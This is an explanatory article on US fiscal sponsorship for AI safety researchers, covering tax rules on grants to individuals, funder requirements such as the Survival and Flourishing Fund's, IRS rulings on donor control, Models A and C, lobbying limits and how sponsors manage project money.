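# Fiscal sponsorship for AI safety researchers

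## Why a research grant often needs a charity to receive it

In fiscal sponsorship, a charity takes legal responsibility for money that donors give to support a project the charity did not start. The charity, or fiscal sponsor, receives the grants, keeps the accounts, pays the staff and answers to the tax authority for the sponsored project's spending. Arts groups, public health programmes and conservation campaigns in the United States use this arrangement, as do a number of projects in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. An AI safety researcher may be in line for a grant but not employed by a university, company or charity.

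Three US charities sponsor AI safety projects. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that also sponsors other projects. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supports university research groups and sponsors some independent projects. Ashgro, according to its *FAQs*, sponsors AI safety projects that are small or may be temporary, such as one independent researcher with a grant or a new five-person policy group.

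Suppose a funder wants to give $200,000 to three researchers who live in the United States, Brazil and Germany and have no employer in common. The funder could pay each of them directly, or it could pay a university, a new charity that the three set up to receive the grant, or a fiscal sponsor. Which of these options are available depends first on the kind of funder.

### What different funders may lawfully do

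A person who gives from a personal bank account can pay the three researchers directly and loses only the tax deduction, which US law allows for gifts to charities but not to individuals. Larger donors have often already put their money into a donor-advised fund or a private foundation and taken the deduction, and Congress has set conditions on how that money can be given out.

Most of those conditions depend on whether the recipient is a 501(c)(3) public charity. Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts charitable, scientific and educational organisations from income tax. A public charity is a 501(c)(3) organisation that has broad public support or is a certain type of institution, such as a university. A private foundation is also exempt but usually gets its money from one person, family or company.

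A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. Under the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), the account tracks the contributions of particular donors, the charity owns and controls it, and the donor expects to advise on how the charity invests or distributes the money. The statutory term for the charity is "sponsoring organization", which is unrelated to fiscal sponsorship. Section 4966 taxes any payment from the account to an individual, regardless of where the person lives or how good their work is. The charity owes 20% of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the payment owes another 5%, up to $10,000. On the $200,000 grant, the charity would owe $40,000 and the manager $10,000. Few charities would approve such a payment, so the tax works as a ban.

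A donor who wants to fund individuals can use an account that pays for travel, study or similar purposes. Such an account is not a donor-advised fund if a committee chooses the recipients, the charity appoints every committee member, the donor and related parties do not control the committee, and the committee follows an objective procedure that the charity's board approved in advance. This arrangement suits a scholarship programme but not a donor who has already chosen the recipients.

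Private foundations have more freedom under section 4945. They may make grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has approved their grant-making procedure in advance. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, a foundation must show that it selects people objectively from a group broad enough to count as a charitable class, that its procedure makes them likely to do the work, and that it will collect reports from them. The grant must also have a permitted purpose, which for a researcher who is not studying for a degree means achieving a specific objective, producing a report or similar product, or improving a scientific or other skill.

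The accounting firm RSM gives the 2026 fee for this approval as $3,500. In early 2026 the IRS was issuing 80% of its decisions on the application, Form 8940, within 215 days, but a foundation that has heard nothing after 45 days may treat its procedure as approved. If the IRS later refuses, a 1981 ruling protects the remaining instalments of fixed-sum grants that the foundation awarded in the meantime, though not renewals. One approval also covers later programmes that follow materially the same procedure, so a foundation with a yearly fellowship can spread the effort over many grants. A foundation that wants to help three particular people once benefits much less, and choosing them in advance is hard to reconcile with a rule about selection from a broad class.

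Grants to organisations are simpler if the organisation is a public charity. If a foundation funds any other kind of organisation, such as an unincorporated group of researchers, it takes on a duty called expenditure responsibility. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must look into the recipient's history and managers before it pays. It must also get a signed commitment to repay any money not used for the grant's purpose, collect regular reports, and report the grant in detail on its own tax return. If it fails to do any of these things, the grant is taxable. One foundation left a grant off its return and added it on an amended return after the due date, and the IRS still held the grant taxable. The same duty applies to a charity that makes a grant from a donor-advised fund to an organisation that is not a public charity.

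Charities outside the United States usually have no IRS letter. A private foundation can instead ask a lawyer, accountant or enrolled agent (a federally licensed tax adviser) for an equivalency determination, written advice that the charity would qualify as a US public charity. According to the IRS, the foundation can generally rely on that advice for two consecutive tax periods. Without it, expenditure responsibility applies. Regulations that the Treasury proposed in November 2023 would apply the same procedure to donor-advised funds, but they were not final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* (2026).

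Public charities have the most freedom when making grants because they don't have to exercise expenditure responsibility. They must still operate exclusively for charitable purposes, so the law firm Quarles, in *Risks in Making Foundation Grants to Organizations Awaiting Their Tax Exemption*, advises them to take care with recipients that the IRS has not yet recognised.

Only the rule against payments from donor-advised funds to individuals comes close to a prohibition. The other rules create work that a funder can do but may prefer to avoid. Ashgro reports that some grantmakers, most commonly donor-advised funds and private foundations, require the recipient to be a public charity.

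### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a large source of grants for AI safety, although it holds no money itself. It organises panels of evaluators and publishes their recommendations to its main funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and a separate grantmaking body then pays the grants. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the total for that round at $34.33 million, some of it conditional on matching donations. SFF estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million for all its 2026 rounds, which also cover causes such as climate change and animal welfare.

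The rules that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) updated in March exclude individuals and independent researchers who have no fiscal sponsor. The agreement with the sponsor must exist before the researcher applies. The three researchers would therefore have to find a charity willing to take them on before anyone had promised them money, and a round then takes six to eight months from launch to results. (Smaller "speculation grants" move faster, often within a few weeks.)

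Charities in most countries may apply, but not those in countries the US government has declared foreign adversaries. Companies may also apply, normally only from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and background checks on them can take one to three months. A charity typically receives its money about 20 business days after approval, though checks by a donor-advised fund can add one to three months. The use of donor-advised funds probably explains the rule on individuals, because at least some of the money passes through these accounts, which cannot pay them. Some other funders do pay individuals.

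### A university or a new charity

A US university is one of the easiest recipients for a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets one university send several applications if each comes from a distinct lab or project. In its 2025 round, it recommended $170,000 to Cornell University for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab and $101,000 to the University of Toronto for a language-processing group that works on AI safety. Both groups already existed inside their universities. The three researchers have no such group, so a university would have to hire them or engage them as contractors under its own employment rules, even though two of them are abroad, and it would probably deduct overheads from the grant. This route would look better for any of the three who already held a university post.

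Researchers could avoid needing a host by founding their own charity. In the United States, the founders first register a nonprofit corporation with a state, appoint a board of directors, adopt bylaws and obtain a federal tax number. They then ask the IRS to recognise the corporation under section 501(c)(3), using Form 1023 or the shorter Form 1023-EZ. The IRS's *Form 1023 and 1023-EZ* lists the fees as $600 and $275, respectively.

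Only small organisations can use the short form. The IRS's *Do you have the required financial information?* sets limits of $250,000 in total assets and $50,000 in gross receipts a year, and the receipts limit covers past years and the next three. A $200,000 grant would exceed that limit unless the funder spread the payments over at least four years and the charity raised almost nothing else. So the three researchers would almost certainly need the full form.

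The IRS decides short applications much faster than full ones. In early 2026 it was deciding 80% of short applications within 22 days, or within 120 days if it wanted more information or a further review. It was deciding 80% of full applications within 191 days as of 26 January, according to Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn’t recognized name change?* Full applications that had arrived after 8 September 2025 had not yet reached a reviewer.

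These waiting times could get longer. *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the IRS division responsible for charities lost 723 employees, about 32% of its workforce, between January 2025 and January 2026. A government shutdown in October 2025 also stopped most IRS operations for 24 business days. Requests for decisions on exempt status and related matters rose from 110,677 in fiscal year 2021 to 142,150 in fiscal year 2025. The division kept pace in 2025 by processing 144,953 requests, but many of the departing employees were still officially employed then. TIGTA expected their loss to affect later work but did not estimate the effect on waiting times.

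Founders can ask the IRS to take a full application out of turn. The IRS's *Applying for exemption* lists a pending grant as an acceptable reason if losing it would harm the organisation's ability to keep operating. The exemption normally reaches back to the date of incorporation if the founders apply within 27 months. That settles the charity's own tax position but does little to help a funder that wants to see the letter before it pays. Quarles suggests that a private foundation in this position point the new charity to a fiscal sponsor for the interim. Even after the letter arrives, a separate charity has running costs every year, and this one would still have to work out how to pay people in Brazil and Germany.

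### A fiscal sponsor

A fiscal sponsor already has its IRS determination letter, so the researchers need the sponsor's agreement instead of a decision from the IRS. The funder pays a public charity, so it doesn't have to exercise expenditure responsibility or pay an individual. Ashgro works with projects based in most countries, so being in different countries need not rule the three researchers out.

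However, the charity must control the money for the arrangement to be lawful. A private foundation's grant to an organisation may end up with an individual for study or similar purposes. Under IRS rules, such a grant is exempt from the restrictions on grants to individuals only if the foundation has not earmarked the money for a named person and the organisation itself controls the selection of the recipient.

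The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations have a separate column for the charity that legally receives each grant, which may differ from the project the grant is for. Ashgro is listed for eight recommendations (one shared with another charity), including $200,000 for AI Safety Camp. BERI is listed for three, including $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab. Rethink Priorities is listed for four, two of which were for its own research teams. Other charities received grants for research led by one person, with $202,000 for James Payor's research going to the Good Forever Foundation and $258,000 for John Wentworth's going to Lightcone Infrastructure. The announcement does not give the terms between each charity and its project, so some of these arrangements may not be fiscal sponsorship in the strict sense.

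Fiscal sponsorship is much older than the field of AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is On the Rise* (2023) traces it at least to 1959, when the Massachusetts Health Research Institute in Boston began to offer a form of it for public health research. As it spread, John Edie of the Council on Foundations and others warned that people could misuse it. Greg Colvin, a San Francisco lawyer, responded with a guide to its lawful forms, *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways to Do It Right* (1993), which helped make the model respectable. In a survey from 2022 and 2023, 100 of the 696 sponsors contacted replied. Together they managed more than $2.6 billion for over 12,000 projects, and nearly three quarters had started sponsoring since 2000. Twenty-eight percent had paused or stopped taking new projects during the survey period, most often because they lacked the capacity to run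 them.

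## What makes an arrangement fiscal sponsorship

No US statute defines fiscal sponsorship. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy*, Treasury attorney-adviser Amber MacKenzie told a conference in May 2026 that the IRS would define it for the first time and that practitioners might not all agree on what it is. In the meantime, lawyers rely on older, narrower rules about who has received a gift when a donor pays a charity and the money ends up with somebody else. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of HR 9721* (2026), a congressional staff paper on a fiscal sponsorship bill, cites a 1943 court case, IRS rulings from the 1960s and Colvin's guide.

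### The legal test

The case for letting a donor deduct a gift to a fiscal sponsor rests on four premises:

1. A donor may deduct a gift to a US charity, but generally not a gift to an individual or a foreign charity.
2. A charity is the real recipient of a gift only if it has full control of the money and discretion over its use.
3. The sponsor has that control and discretion.
4. The sponsor uses the money for its own charitable purposes, and so remains a charity.

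It follows that the donor has made a gift to the sponsor and may deduct it.

Discretion and control here mean the legal power to decide how to use the money, including the power to refuse the project's requests. The IRS developed the test in a series of revenue rulings, which are its published opinions on how tax law applies to particular facts.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 63-252* (1963) dealt with gifts to US charities that send money to foreign ones. A foreign charity is in much the same position as a researcher with no employer, because donors cannot deduct direct gifts to either. Of five examples, the IRS refused the deduction in three, where a foreign charity had set up a US one to collect for it, where a US charity's charter committed it to send its contributions abroad, and where donors gave to a campaign that a US charity had agreed to run for a foreign one. It reasoned that the US charity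 in these cases was "only nominally the donee". It allowed the deduction where a US charity reviewed and approved particular grants and paid them from its general funds, and where the foreign body was just an administrative arm that the US charity controlled completely.

None of these examples quite fits a sponsor that raises money for a named project, but the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966) covers one. Some Americans who wanted to fund research and other projects at one foreign organisation had formed a US charity, whose name suggested the connection. Its board reviewed each request and allowed fundraising for a project only after approving it. The board could withdraw its approval at any time and spend the money on other charitable work. Grantees had to account for their spending, and the charity refused any gift that the donor required it to pass to the foreign organisation. The IRS let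 donors deduct their gifts. In a 2022 talk, Colvin traced the ruling to the Israel Educational Fund, which raised millions of dollars to rebuild schools and colleges in Israel. Lawyers for the United Jewish Appeal, a US Jewish charity, spent years negotiating with the IRS to obtain the ruling.

The foreign organisations in those rulings were themselves charitable, unlike an unaffiliated researcher. In *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), the IRS let a charity keep its exemption after it had paid money to organisations without 501(c)(3) status. The IRS allowed this because the charity funded only specific projects that furthered its own purposes, retained control and discretion over the money, and kept records of its use. The ruling protects only the sponsor's status, but the donor's deduction depends on that status.

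Suppose a charity accepts the $200,000 and has bound itself to pass it on to the three researchers in the United States, Brazil and Germany. The charity has no discretion over the money, so the third premise is false, even though it is still a charity and AI safety research may well serve its purposes. The donor has in effect paid three individuals and loses the deduction. If the donor is a private foundation, it would have to meet the stricter rules for recipients that are not public charities. The charity may lose its exemption and the project may lose its funding, as Colvin (1993) warned in *Fiscal Sponsorship*.

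In a lawful fiscal sponsorship, unlike a bare pass-through, the charity could have stopped its payment to the project. The payments can look identical, since in both arrangements a donor pays a charity and the charity pays the project.

### Fiscal agents, regranters and service providers

Many people still call a sponsor a "fiscal agent", a usage Colvin set out to end. In law, an agent acts for a principal who has the right to direct it. If the charity were the project's agent, it would take direction from the project, but the test requires the charity to direct the project.

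Sponsors' own descriptions can make it unclear what a donor's tax deduction depends on. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* is an offer from Convergence Analysis, a US charity that does its own AI safety research and hosts a few outside teams. It presents the sponsor as the "receiving charity" for a project. Researchers need a sponsor to receive money, but the deduction depends on the sponsor overseeing how the project uses that money, which the offer also mentions.

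A regranting platform gives selected people a budget and lets them choose which projects to fund, whereas a fiscal sponsor usually takes on a project that finds its own funders. As Colvin notes, people also use the word "regranting" for Model C sponsorship, in which the sponsor receives one grant and makes another. If a regranter chooses a researcher but the money can go only to a charity, the researcher may still need a sponsor.

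An employer of record is a company that legally employs a worker in the worker's own country on behalf of another organisation. It runs payroll and follows local employment law, while the other organisation directs the work and supplies the money. A sponsor might hire one to employ the researchers in Brazil and Germany. The company cannot replace the sponsor, because a donor's payment to it does not count as a charitable gift.

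Operations support is harder to distinguish from fiscal sponsorship, because the same organisation often sells both. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, written by a member of the Rethink Priorities team that sells both, describes sponsorship as using another organisation's legal and tax-exempt status, and operations support as part-time help from specialists in finance, hiring, law or events. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) A project with its own charity can buy such help and keep control of its money. Stephanie Petit, who wrote the third edition of the guide with Colvin, says in *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship?* (2012) that the sponsor is in charge in Models A and C, while a charity that only buys back-office help remains in charge itself.

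### Model A and Model C

The two most widely used forms are comprehensive sponsorship (Model A), in which the project is legally part of the sponsor, and grant-relationship sponsorship (Model C), in which the sponsor makes grants to a separate person or entity. *The Models*, a summary of the guide's third edition, lists the other four: a project that an independent contractor carries out for the sponsor (Model B), a group exemption that covers subordinate organisations (Model D), administrative help alone (Model F) and a limited liability company that the sponsor owns (Model L).

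| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | The project has none apart from the sponsor | The project belongs to a separate person or entity |
| Employment | Staff work for the sponsor, as employees or volunteers | The grantee works independently or employs its own staff |
| Liability | The sponsor is liable, as for any of its programmes | The grantee is liable for its own debts and conduct |
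| Code and papers | The sponsor owns the rights | The grantee usually owns them, unless the agreement differs |
| Researcher's tax | The researcher pays income tax on a salary | The grantee files its own return and pays any tax due |
| Reporting | The sponsor includes the project in its own tax return | The grantee reports its spending and progress to the sponsor |

Control is hardly an issue under Model A, because the charity is spending its own money on its own staff. Colvin considers it the model least vulnerable to an IRS challenge. Ashgro generally uses Model A and hires the project lead as an employee.

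In return, the sponsor takes on risk. Founders who approach funders speak for the sponsor, and Colvin warns that their promises may bind it even if they are not yet its employees. The founders gain some protection. Takagi (2016), a nonprofit lawyer, writes in the overview *Fiscal Sponsorship* that people who manage a Model A project act as the sponsor's agents, so the sponsor's insurance may cover them. The Nonprofit Law Blog recommends making any committee that guides the project an internal body of the sponsor, so that the sponsor's insurance and limited liability also protect its members.

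Model C needs more care, and Colvin sets out the procedure in seven steps. The researcher submits a written application describing a specific project. The sponsor checks that the project is charitable and suits its own purposes, its board approves the project, and the two sides sign a grant agreement. Fundraising starts only after that, and funders learn in writing that the sponsor keeps control of the money. The sponsor records each donation as its own income and pays it out as a grant. The researcher then reports on spending and progress.

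The order of approval and funding matters because approving a project is the main way a sponsor exercises discretion. A sponsor that first hears of a project when the cheque arrives looks much more like a conduit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires researchers to have an agreement with a sponsor before they apply, which fits this order, though that may not be the reason for the rule.

Model C can also go wrong in fundraising. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog, the people behind the project should raise money as authorised volunteers of the sponsor. If the grantee raises money for itself, the sponsor becomes only a conduit, and an entity that raises money as the sponsor's agent may have to register as a commercial fundraiser in some states. The blog also advises that Model C grants normally pay for a defined project rather than general running costs, because section 501(c)(3) does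 not bind the grantee in its other activities.

The sponsor's own liability under Model C is narrow. Colvin limits it essentially to choosing and paying the grantee properly and monitoring the grant with reasonable care. The U.S. Senate's *SPONSOR Act* (2026), a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in February 2026, would make sponsors liable for separate grantees as well as for in-house projects, according to *Senator Cruz’s proposed legislation threatens fiscal sponsorship of charitable activities*. Model C would then lose much of its appeal to sponsors.

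Neither model passes the sponsor's tax exemption on to the researcher. Ashgro tells its project leads to expect normal income tax on their salaries. If the three researchers split the $200,000 equally under Model C, each would receive about $67,000, before the sponsor's fee, as a grant rather than a wage. They would have to work out the tax under their own countries' rules and arrange their own insurance.

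Under Model A, the public gets little information about individual projects. The charity combines a project's income and spending with its own on Form 990, an annual return that anyone can read. Takagi points out that a project can become "hidden" among the charity's other projects, which makes oversight harder for regulators and donors. In April 2026 the Treasury announced plans to revise the form, partly to make sponsorship more visible, according to the National Law Review's *IRS Form 990 Is Changing; Here's Why Your Nonprofit Should Pay Attention* (2026).

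The Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act, the House bill that the Joint Committee on Taxation described, would go further by requiring sponsors in most cases to report each project's activities, the amount made available to it, the officer in charge of the arrangement, and the arrangement's start and end dates, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *HR 9721* (2026). The House Ways and Means Committee approved the bill by 23 votes to 15 on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker's *Smucker Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act Advances Through Ways and Means* (2026). CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money* reports that the bill would also put a 20% tax on money improperly routed through a sponsor, rising to 100% if nobody corrects the problem.

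Models A and C differ so much that some lawyers would reserve the term "fiscal sponsorship" for Model A. The Nonprofit Law Blog supports this, partly because its writer fears that legislators who see only one kind of sponsorship will write rules that harm both. The writer considers Model C legitimate but would call it something else.

### A donor who wants to support a friend

Suppose a donor offers a sponsor $50,000 for AI safety research on condition that it goes to a friend. Church Law & Tax's *IRS Letter Ruling 200250029* describes a close precedent from 1961, in which a donor gave money to a university and required it to fund one professor's research project. Funding research is part of a university's purpose, but this university had no discretion over the money, so the IRS treated the professor as the real recipient and refused the deduction.

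A gift may not be deductible even if the donor says the charity can use it for something else. *Conduit Organizations* (Huetter and Brockner, 1996), a training text for IRS staff, describes a ministry that supported theology students. Each student found donors, who gave to the ministry, and the ministry credited their gifts to that student's account. One student's parents gave $16,000 and said they understood that the ministry could use it for something else. Their son received $16,243 from the contributions credited to his account. The parents admitted that they would not have given if he had not been involved, and the IRS refused the deduction. The ministry had some power to reallocate money that departing students left behind, but this came to only $8,202 out of $1.7 million in 1987.

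The same text contrasts this with a 1964 case about a Christian mission in Africa. The donors had four missionaries in mind and based the size of their gifts on what those four needed. But the mission pooled the money for missionaries' support and distributed it under its own policy, so a missionary could receive more or less than the donors had given. The donors knew this, and the Tax Court allowed the deduction.

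Few research funders would accept pooling of that kind. They can instead support a project, because the law treats a gift for a project differently from a gift for a person (Church Law & Tax, *Private Letter Ruling 9733015*). The donor's friend may lead the project if the sponsor has approved the work on its merits. Colvin also requires the sponsor to keep the right to replace the people doing the work if they do not perform.

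That condition is easy to meet for a policy group with five staff, who could carry on under a new director. It is harder to meet for an independent researcher whose unusual agenda nobody else would pursue. If no one can finish the work, Colvin notes, the sponsor must use the money as close as possible to the way the donor intended. The sponsor still has real power in such a case, but there is very little difference between funding the project and funding the person.

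### A sponsor that never refuses

A sponsor that tries to attract projects by promising never to turn down a request gives up the power on which the deduction depends. In the 1966 case, the board could refuse any request "in its absolute discretion", and the IRS relied on the board's control over the money.

A sponsor that keeps the right to refuse but has never used it is a less clear case. In *Graves v. Commissioner*, a 1994 Tax Court case that Huetter and Brockner discuss, parents paid the Owl Foundation the exact cost of their children's private schooling plus 15%. The foundation paid the schools, called the payments scholarships and never refused one to a child whose parents had paid. The court held that no part of the parents' money was a charitable contribution. The IRS had already revoked the foundation's exemption.

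But the Owl Foundation had other problems. It took no scholarship applications, its donors were buying schooling for their own children, and its president spent some of the surplus on himself. An honest sponsor may also have no refusals on record. Takagi observes that a sponsor has a business reason not to redirect a project's money except in egregious circumstances, since projects would avoid a sponsor that did so lightly. Better signs of control are whether the sponsor rejects some applicants, questions doubtful expenses and reads the reports it receives.

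State law also discourages refusal. If a sponsor has raised money for a particular purpose, the state attorney general may insist that it hold the money in trust for that purpose. State charitable trust law emphasizes what donors were told, which can conflict with federal tax law's emphasis on the sponsor's discretion. Colvin offers two ways to satisfy both. The sponsor can make no commitments and tell everyone that it may spend the money on other charitable work, which is legally simple but unattractive to funders. Or it can hold the money as a restricted fund and spend it only on the purpose for which it was given.

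Under the second method, the board's approval at the start counts as the exercise of discretion. The grant agreement then specifies what the project must do, and lets the sponsor withhold or recover money and give the work to someone else if the project does not do it. So the sponsor can promise to pay only as long as the project does the agreed work.

### A researcher who wants to own the code

Under Model A, the sponsor owns the project's copyrights and trademarks as well as its equipment. A researcher who writes an evaluation tool as an employee of the sponsor should therefore expect the sponsor to own it, unless their agreement says otherwise. The sponsor cannot give the tool away as a favour, because a charity may not use its assets for someone's private benefit.

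Model C suits this researcher better. The sponsor wants an assurance that the grantee will make a reasonable effort to do the work, but it does not seek to own the results. According to *Models of Fiscal Sponsorship*, from the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, the agreement can specify who owns the results and may provide for joint ownership.

If the sponsor releases the code under an open-source licence, the researcher can keep using and changing it after leaving, as anyone can. Ownership matters more to a team that hopes to sell the tool or take an unpublished codebase into its own organisation.

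### A team that wants to campaign for an AI bill

A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby, but the statute, which the IRS quotes in its 1963 ruling, requires that "no substantial part" of its activities be attempts to influence legislation. That phrase is vague, and section 501(h) of the tax code lets most public charities choose to be held to a spending limit instead. Under that option, a charity may spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable expenditure on lobbying, and smaller percentages above that, with a ceiling of $1 million a year.

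There is no such allowance for supporting candidates. Ashgro says it cannot support, for example, a campaign to elect a member of Congress who intends to push for AI safety measures. It can support a paper in favour of a proposed AI safety law only to a limited extent, because it treats the paper as an effort to influence legislation. Non-partisan policy research and analysis are acceptable, so a team could study how a bill's audit requirements would work without using any of the lobbying allowance, but an appeal to legislators to pass the bill would count against that allowance.

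Under Model A, the lobbying limit applies to the sponsor as a whole, so all its in-house projects share one allowance. A research group that spends a few days supporting a bill should use little of it, but a team that exists to get the bill passed could use up what is left for the other projects. The sponsor therefore has good reason to refuse such a team or set a budget for its lobbying.

Model C gives the team more freedom because the team is legally separate from the sponsor and can pay for a campaign with money from other sources. The sponsor must still make sure that its own grant serves charitable purposes within the same limits.

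Charities' lobbying limits have an exception for bills that threaten charities themselves. Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026) suggests that some sponsors could use this "self-defense exception" to lobby on the Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act without it counting toward their limit. A bill to regulate AI developers would not normally qualify.

### Dismissing the project lead, and the founders' autonomy

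Under Model A, the project belongs to the sponsor and its lead is the sponsor's employee, so the sponsor can dismiss the person who brought it the project, within the limits of employment law. *Fiscal Sponsorships*, a 2025 guide from a law clinic at Northeastern University School of Law, gives the example of a community garden that becomes a programme of a larger foundation. The foundation's board can then change the garden's direction.

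If the sponsor holds the grants in a restricted fund, charitable trust law and contract law prevent it from diverting them to another purpose, even if it dismisses the person doing the work. It would have to find a replacement or arrange for another charity to take over the work. Under Model C, the sponsor has no employee to dismiss. It can stop paying a grantee who breaks the agreement, but Colvin thinks a grantee who has kept to it should be able to enforce payment as a contractual right.

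This seems to conflict with how sponsors describe themselves. Rethink Priorities' *Announcing Special Projects* and *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* both say that founders of sponsored projects keep their autonomy and decision-making authority, while Rethink Priorities provides operational and fiduciary oversight. But *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, by a member of the same team writing in a personal capacity, says the sponsor has "ultimate control and responsibility" over a project's assets and liabilities. It warns founders that a sponsor may restrict how they spend money, hire people, travel, plan events and eventually become independent. Sponsors tend to be cautious because a lawsuit against one project can harm all the others.

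Both descriptions can be accurate if the sponsor delegates the autonomy. According to Takagi, a sponsor may delegate the management of a project's money to particular employees or volunteers but must keep final authority. So the founders may choose the research questions, select colleagues and spend within an approved budget, perhaps for years without interference, but the sponsor can withdraw its permission. If the two groups merely shared a legal structure and the sponsor exercised no oversight, the founders would have more freedom, but the arrangement would be hard to defend as sponsorship under the IRS's test.

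A written agreement cannot remove the sponsor's final say, but it can make the sponsor's decisions more predictable by stating which expenses need approval, what the project must deliver, and what happens if the two sides disagree. Northeastern's guide recommends settling these points and the terms for leaving at the start. In Takagi's account, the people who sign a Model A agreement with the sponsor give up ownership and control of the project, but they keep the right to enforce, amend or end the agreement and to have the project transferred to another qualified sponsor.

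Someone must be able to exercise those rights. In 1992 the Save the Manatee Club wanted to leave its sponsor, the Florida Audubon Society, which replied that the club was part of it and had no legal ability to leave. They spent years in court before the club became a separate charity. Colvin concludes that a Model A project needs some legal standing of its own, for instance as an unincorporated association, so that it can be party to the agreement. A group of researchers can form an association fairly easily, but a lone researcher who is also the sponsor's employee will find it harder and would be wise to find a few other people to form one with before signing.

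## How a sponsor holds and spends a project's money

Suppose four AI safety researchers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Kenya have signed a Model A agreement with a sponsor and want $500,000 for a year's work. Their team is legally a programme of the sponsor, so the sponsor applies for the grant, owns the money and takes on the staff. The project lead still makes most of the everyday decisions. Social Impact Commons' *'Model A' Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* (2023), a model contract drafted with a group of US sponsors, shows roughly how the two sides usually divide the work, although each sponsor sets its own terms.

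### Applying for the grant and signing for it

The project lead normally writes the application. The sponsor checks it, adds the legal and financial documents that the funder asks for, and submits it in the sponsor's own name. This review takes time, so the template advises sponsors to tell projects how much notice the sponsor needs before a deadline. Some funders accept only one application per tax number in each round. Projects at the same sponsor share its tax number, so they must agree on which of them applies.

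If the application succeeds, the funder and the sponsor sign the grant agreement. The sponsor needs the lead's approval before signing. Under the template, a contract is void unless the sponsor has reviewed, approved and signed it, so a lead who signs a funder's standard form alone will have to start again.

Many funders also mistakenly name the project as the grantee instead of the sponsor, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects*. This does little harm under Model A, because the project is part of the sponsor. But the founders' own association often has the same name as the project, and if the agreement describes the sponsor as acting for that association, the grant becomes a payment to the association. A private foundation that made this mistake would have needed to exercise expenditure responsibility. It could owe penalty taxes, and the grant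 might not count towards the minimum that a foundation must distribute.

### From the bank account to the budget

The money goes into the sponsor's bank account, and the sponsor's finance staff have to match it to a project. To help with this, the *Project Handbook Change Log* of Social Good Fund, a US sponsor of community projects, recommends that funders put a note on each transfer. Some money does not arrive when expected. In a job advertisement, Ashgro's examples of past tasks include finding out why deposits from a set of grants were not arriving, and working out with the project's staff how to handle the cash-flow problem caused by the grant conditions.

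The sponsor then records the grant as a restricted fund in its accounts. It usually doesn't open a separate bank account for the money, though some government funders require one. Under the template, the sponsor keeps the interest for its general operations unless the donor forbids it. If the balance averaged $112,500 and the bank paid 4% (both assumptions), the sponsor would earn $4,500 a year on top of its fee.

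The template deducts the fee when the money arrives, while some sponsors deduct it as the project spends. A 10% fee on $500,000, for example, would be $50,000. If the funder refuses to pay overheads, the project has to find the money for the fee elsewhere, so the lead should include the fee in the proposed budget from the start.

That leaves $450,000. The sponsor and the lead draw up the annual budget together, and the lead approves it. In this example, they set aside $375,000 for staff and $75,000 for computing, travel and everything else.

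### Salaries, expenses and computing bills

The project lead picks the candidates, but the sponsor must approve every hire, dismissal and disciplinary measure because it is the legal employer. The sponsor also runs payroll and handles employment taxes. The project's restricted fund pays for salaries, the employer's payroll taxes and benefits. Hiring is slowest when the sponsor has never employed anyone in the new hire's state or country and has to register there or find a local partner.

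A researcher pays for an ordinary expense, such as a train ticket, and submits the receipt. The project lead approves it, and the sponsor checks it against its own policy and the funder's conditions. Social Good Fund reimburses employees with their next pay, which can take several weeks. It does not reimburse credit card interest, and it tells project staff not to pay contractors themselves and claim the money back.

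Computing bills are harder to control because they can be large and change from month to month. The cloud account is a contract with a supplier, so the sponsor signs it, but the researchers decide how much computing to use. The template suggests blanket approval for recurring bills such as internet access, so nobody has to approve them each month. A sponsor could treat a cloud account the same way if it also set a monthly cap. Without a cap, an experiment left running over a weekend could use up the money before anyone had a chance to approve the spending.

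A company card avoids the wait for reimbursement, but sponsors restrict who can hold one. Social Good Fund doesn't give cards to independent contractors, so an engineer working on contract could not hold the card that pays for the team's computing.

### Reports and unspent money

Project leaders usually write the reports to funders, since they know what the research has achieved. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship* call for the sponsor to make sure funders receive them on time, and to be able to account for each grant separately. Separate accounting depends on someone assigning every expense to the right grant when it occurs. Another US sponsor, NOPI, makes its projects responsible for that in its *Grant Allocation and Reporting Policy*. A team with two grants that both cover computing should decide early which grant pays for which experiments,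 because sorting out a year of cloud bills afterwards could delay the report and any instalment that depends on it.

Money left at the end of the year stays in the restricted fund. Whether the team can keep spending it depends on the grant agreement. If that agreement has an end date, the lead has to ask the funder for more time, and the sponsor signs the amendment. The template lets the sponsor end the sponsorship after 12 months without activity, or after the lead and the project's committee have failed to respond for three months. The sponsor can then use the remaining money for other purposes that charity law allows.

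### What a restricted fund protects against

According to Colvin's *Doing Right by the Projects*, a sponsor that holds a project's money in a restricted fund may not lawfully spend it on another project or on the sponsor's own overheads, apart from the agreed fee. If the sponsor does, the state attorney general can intervene.

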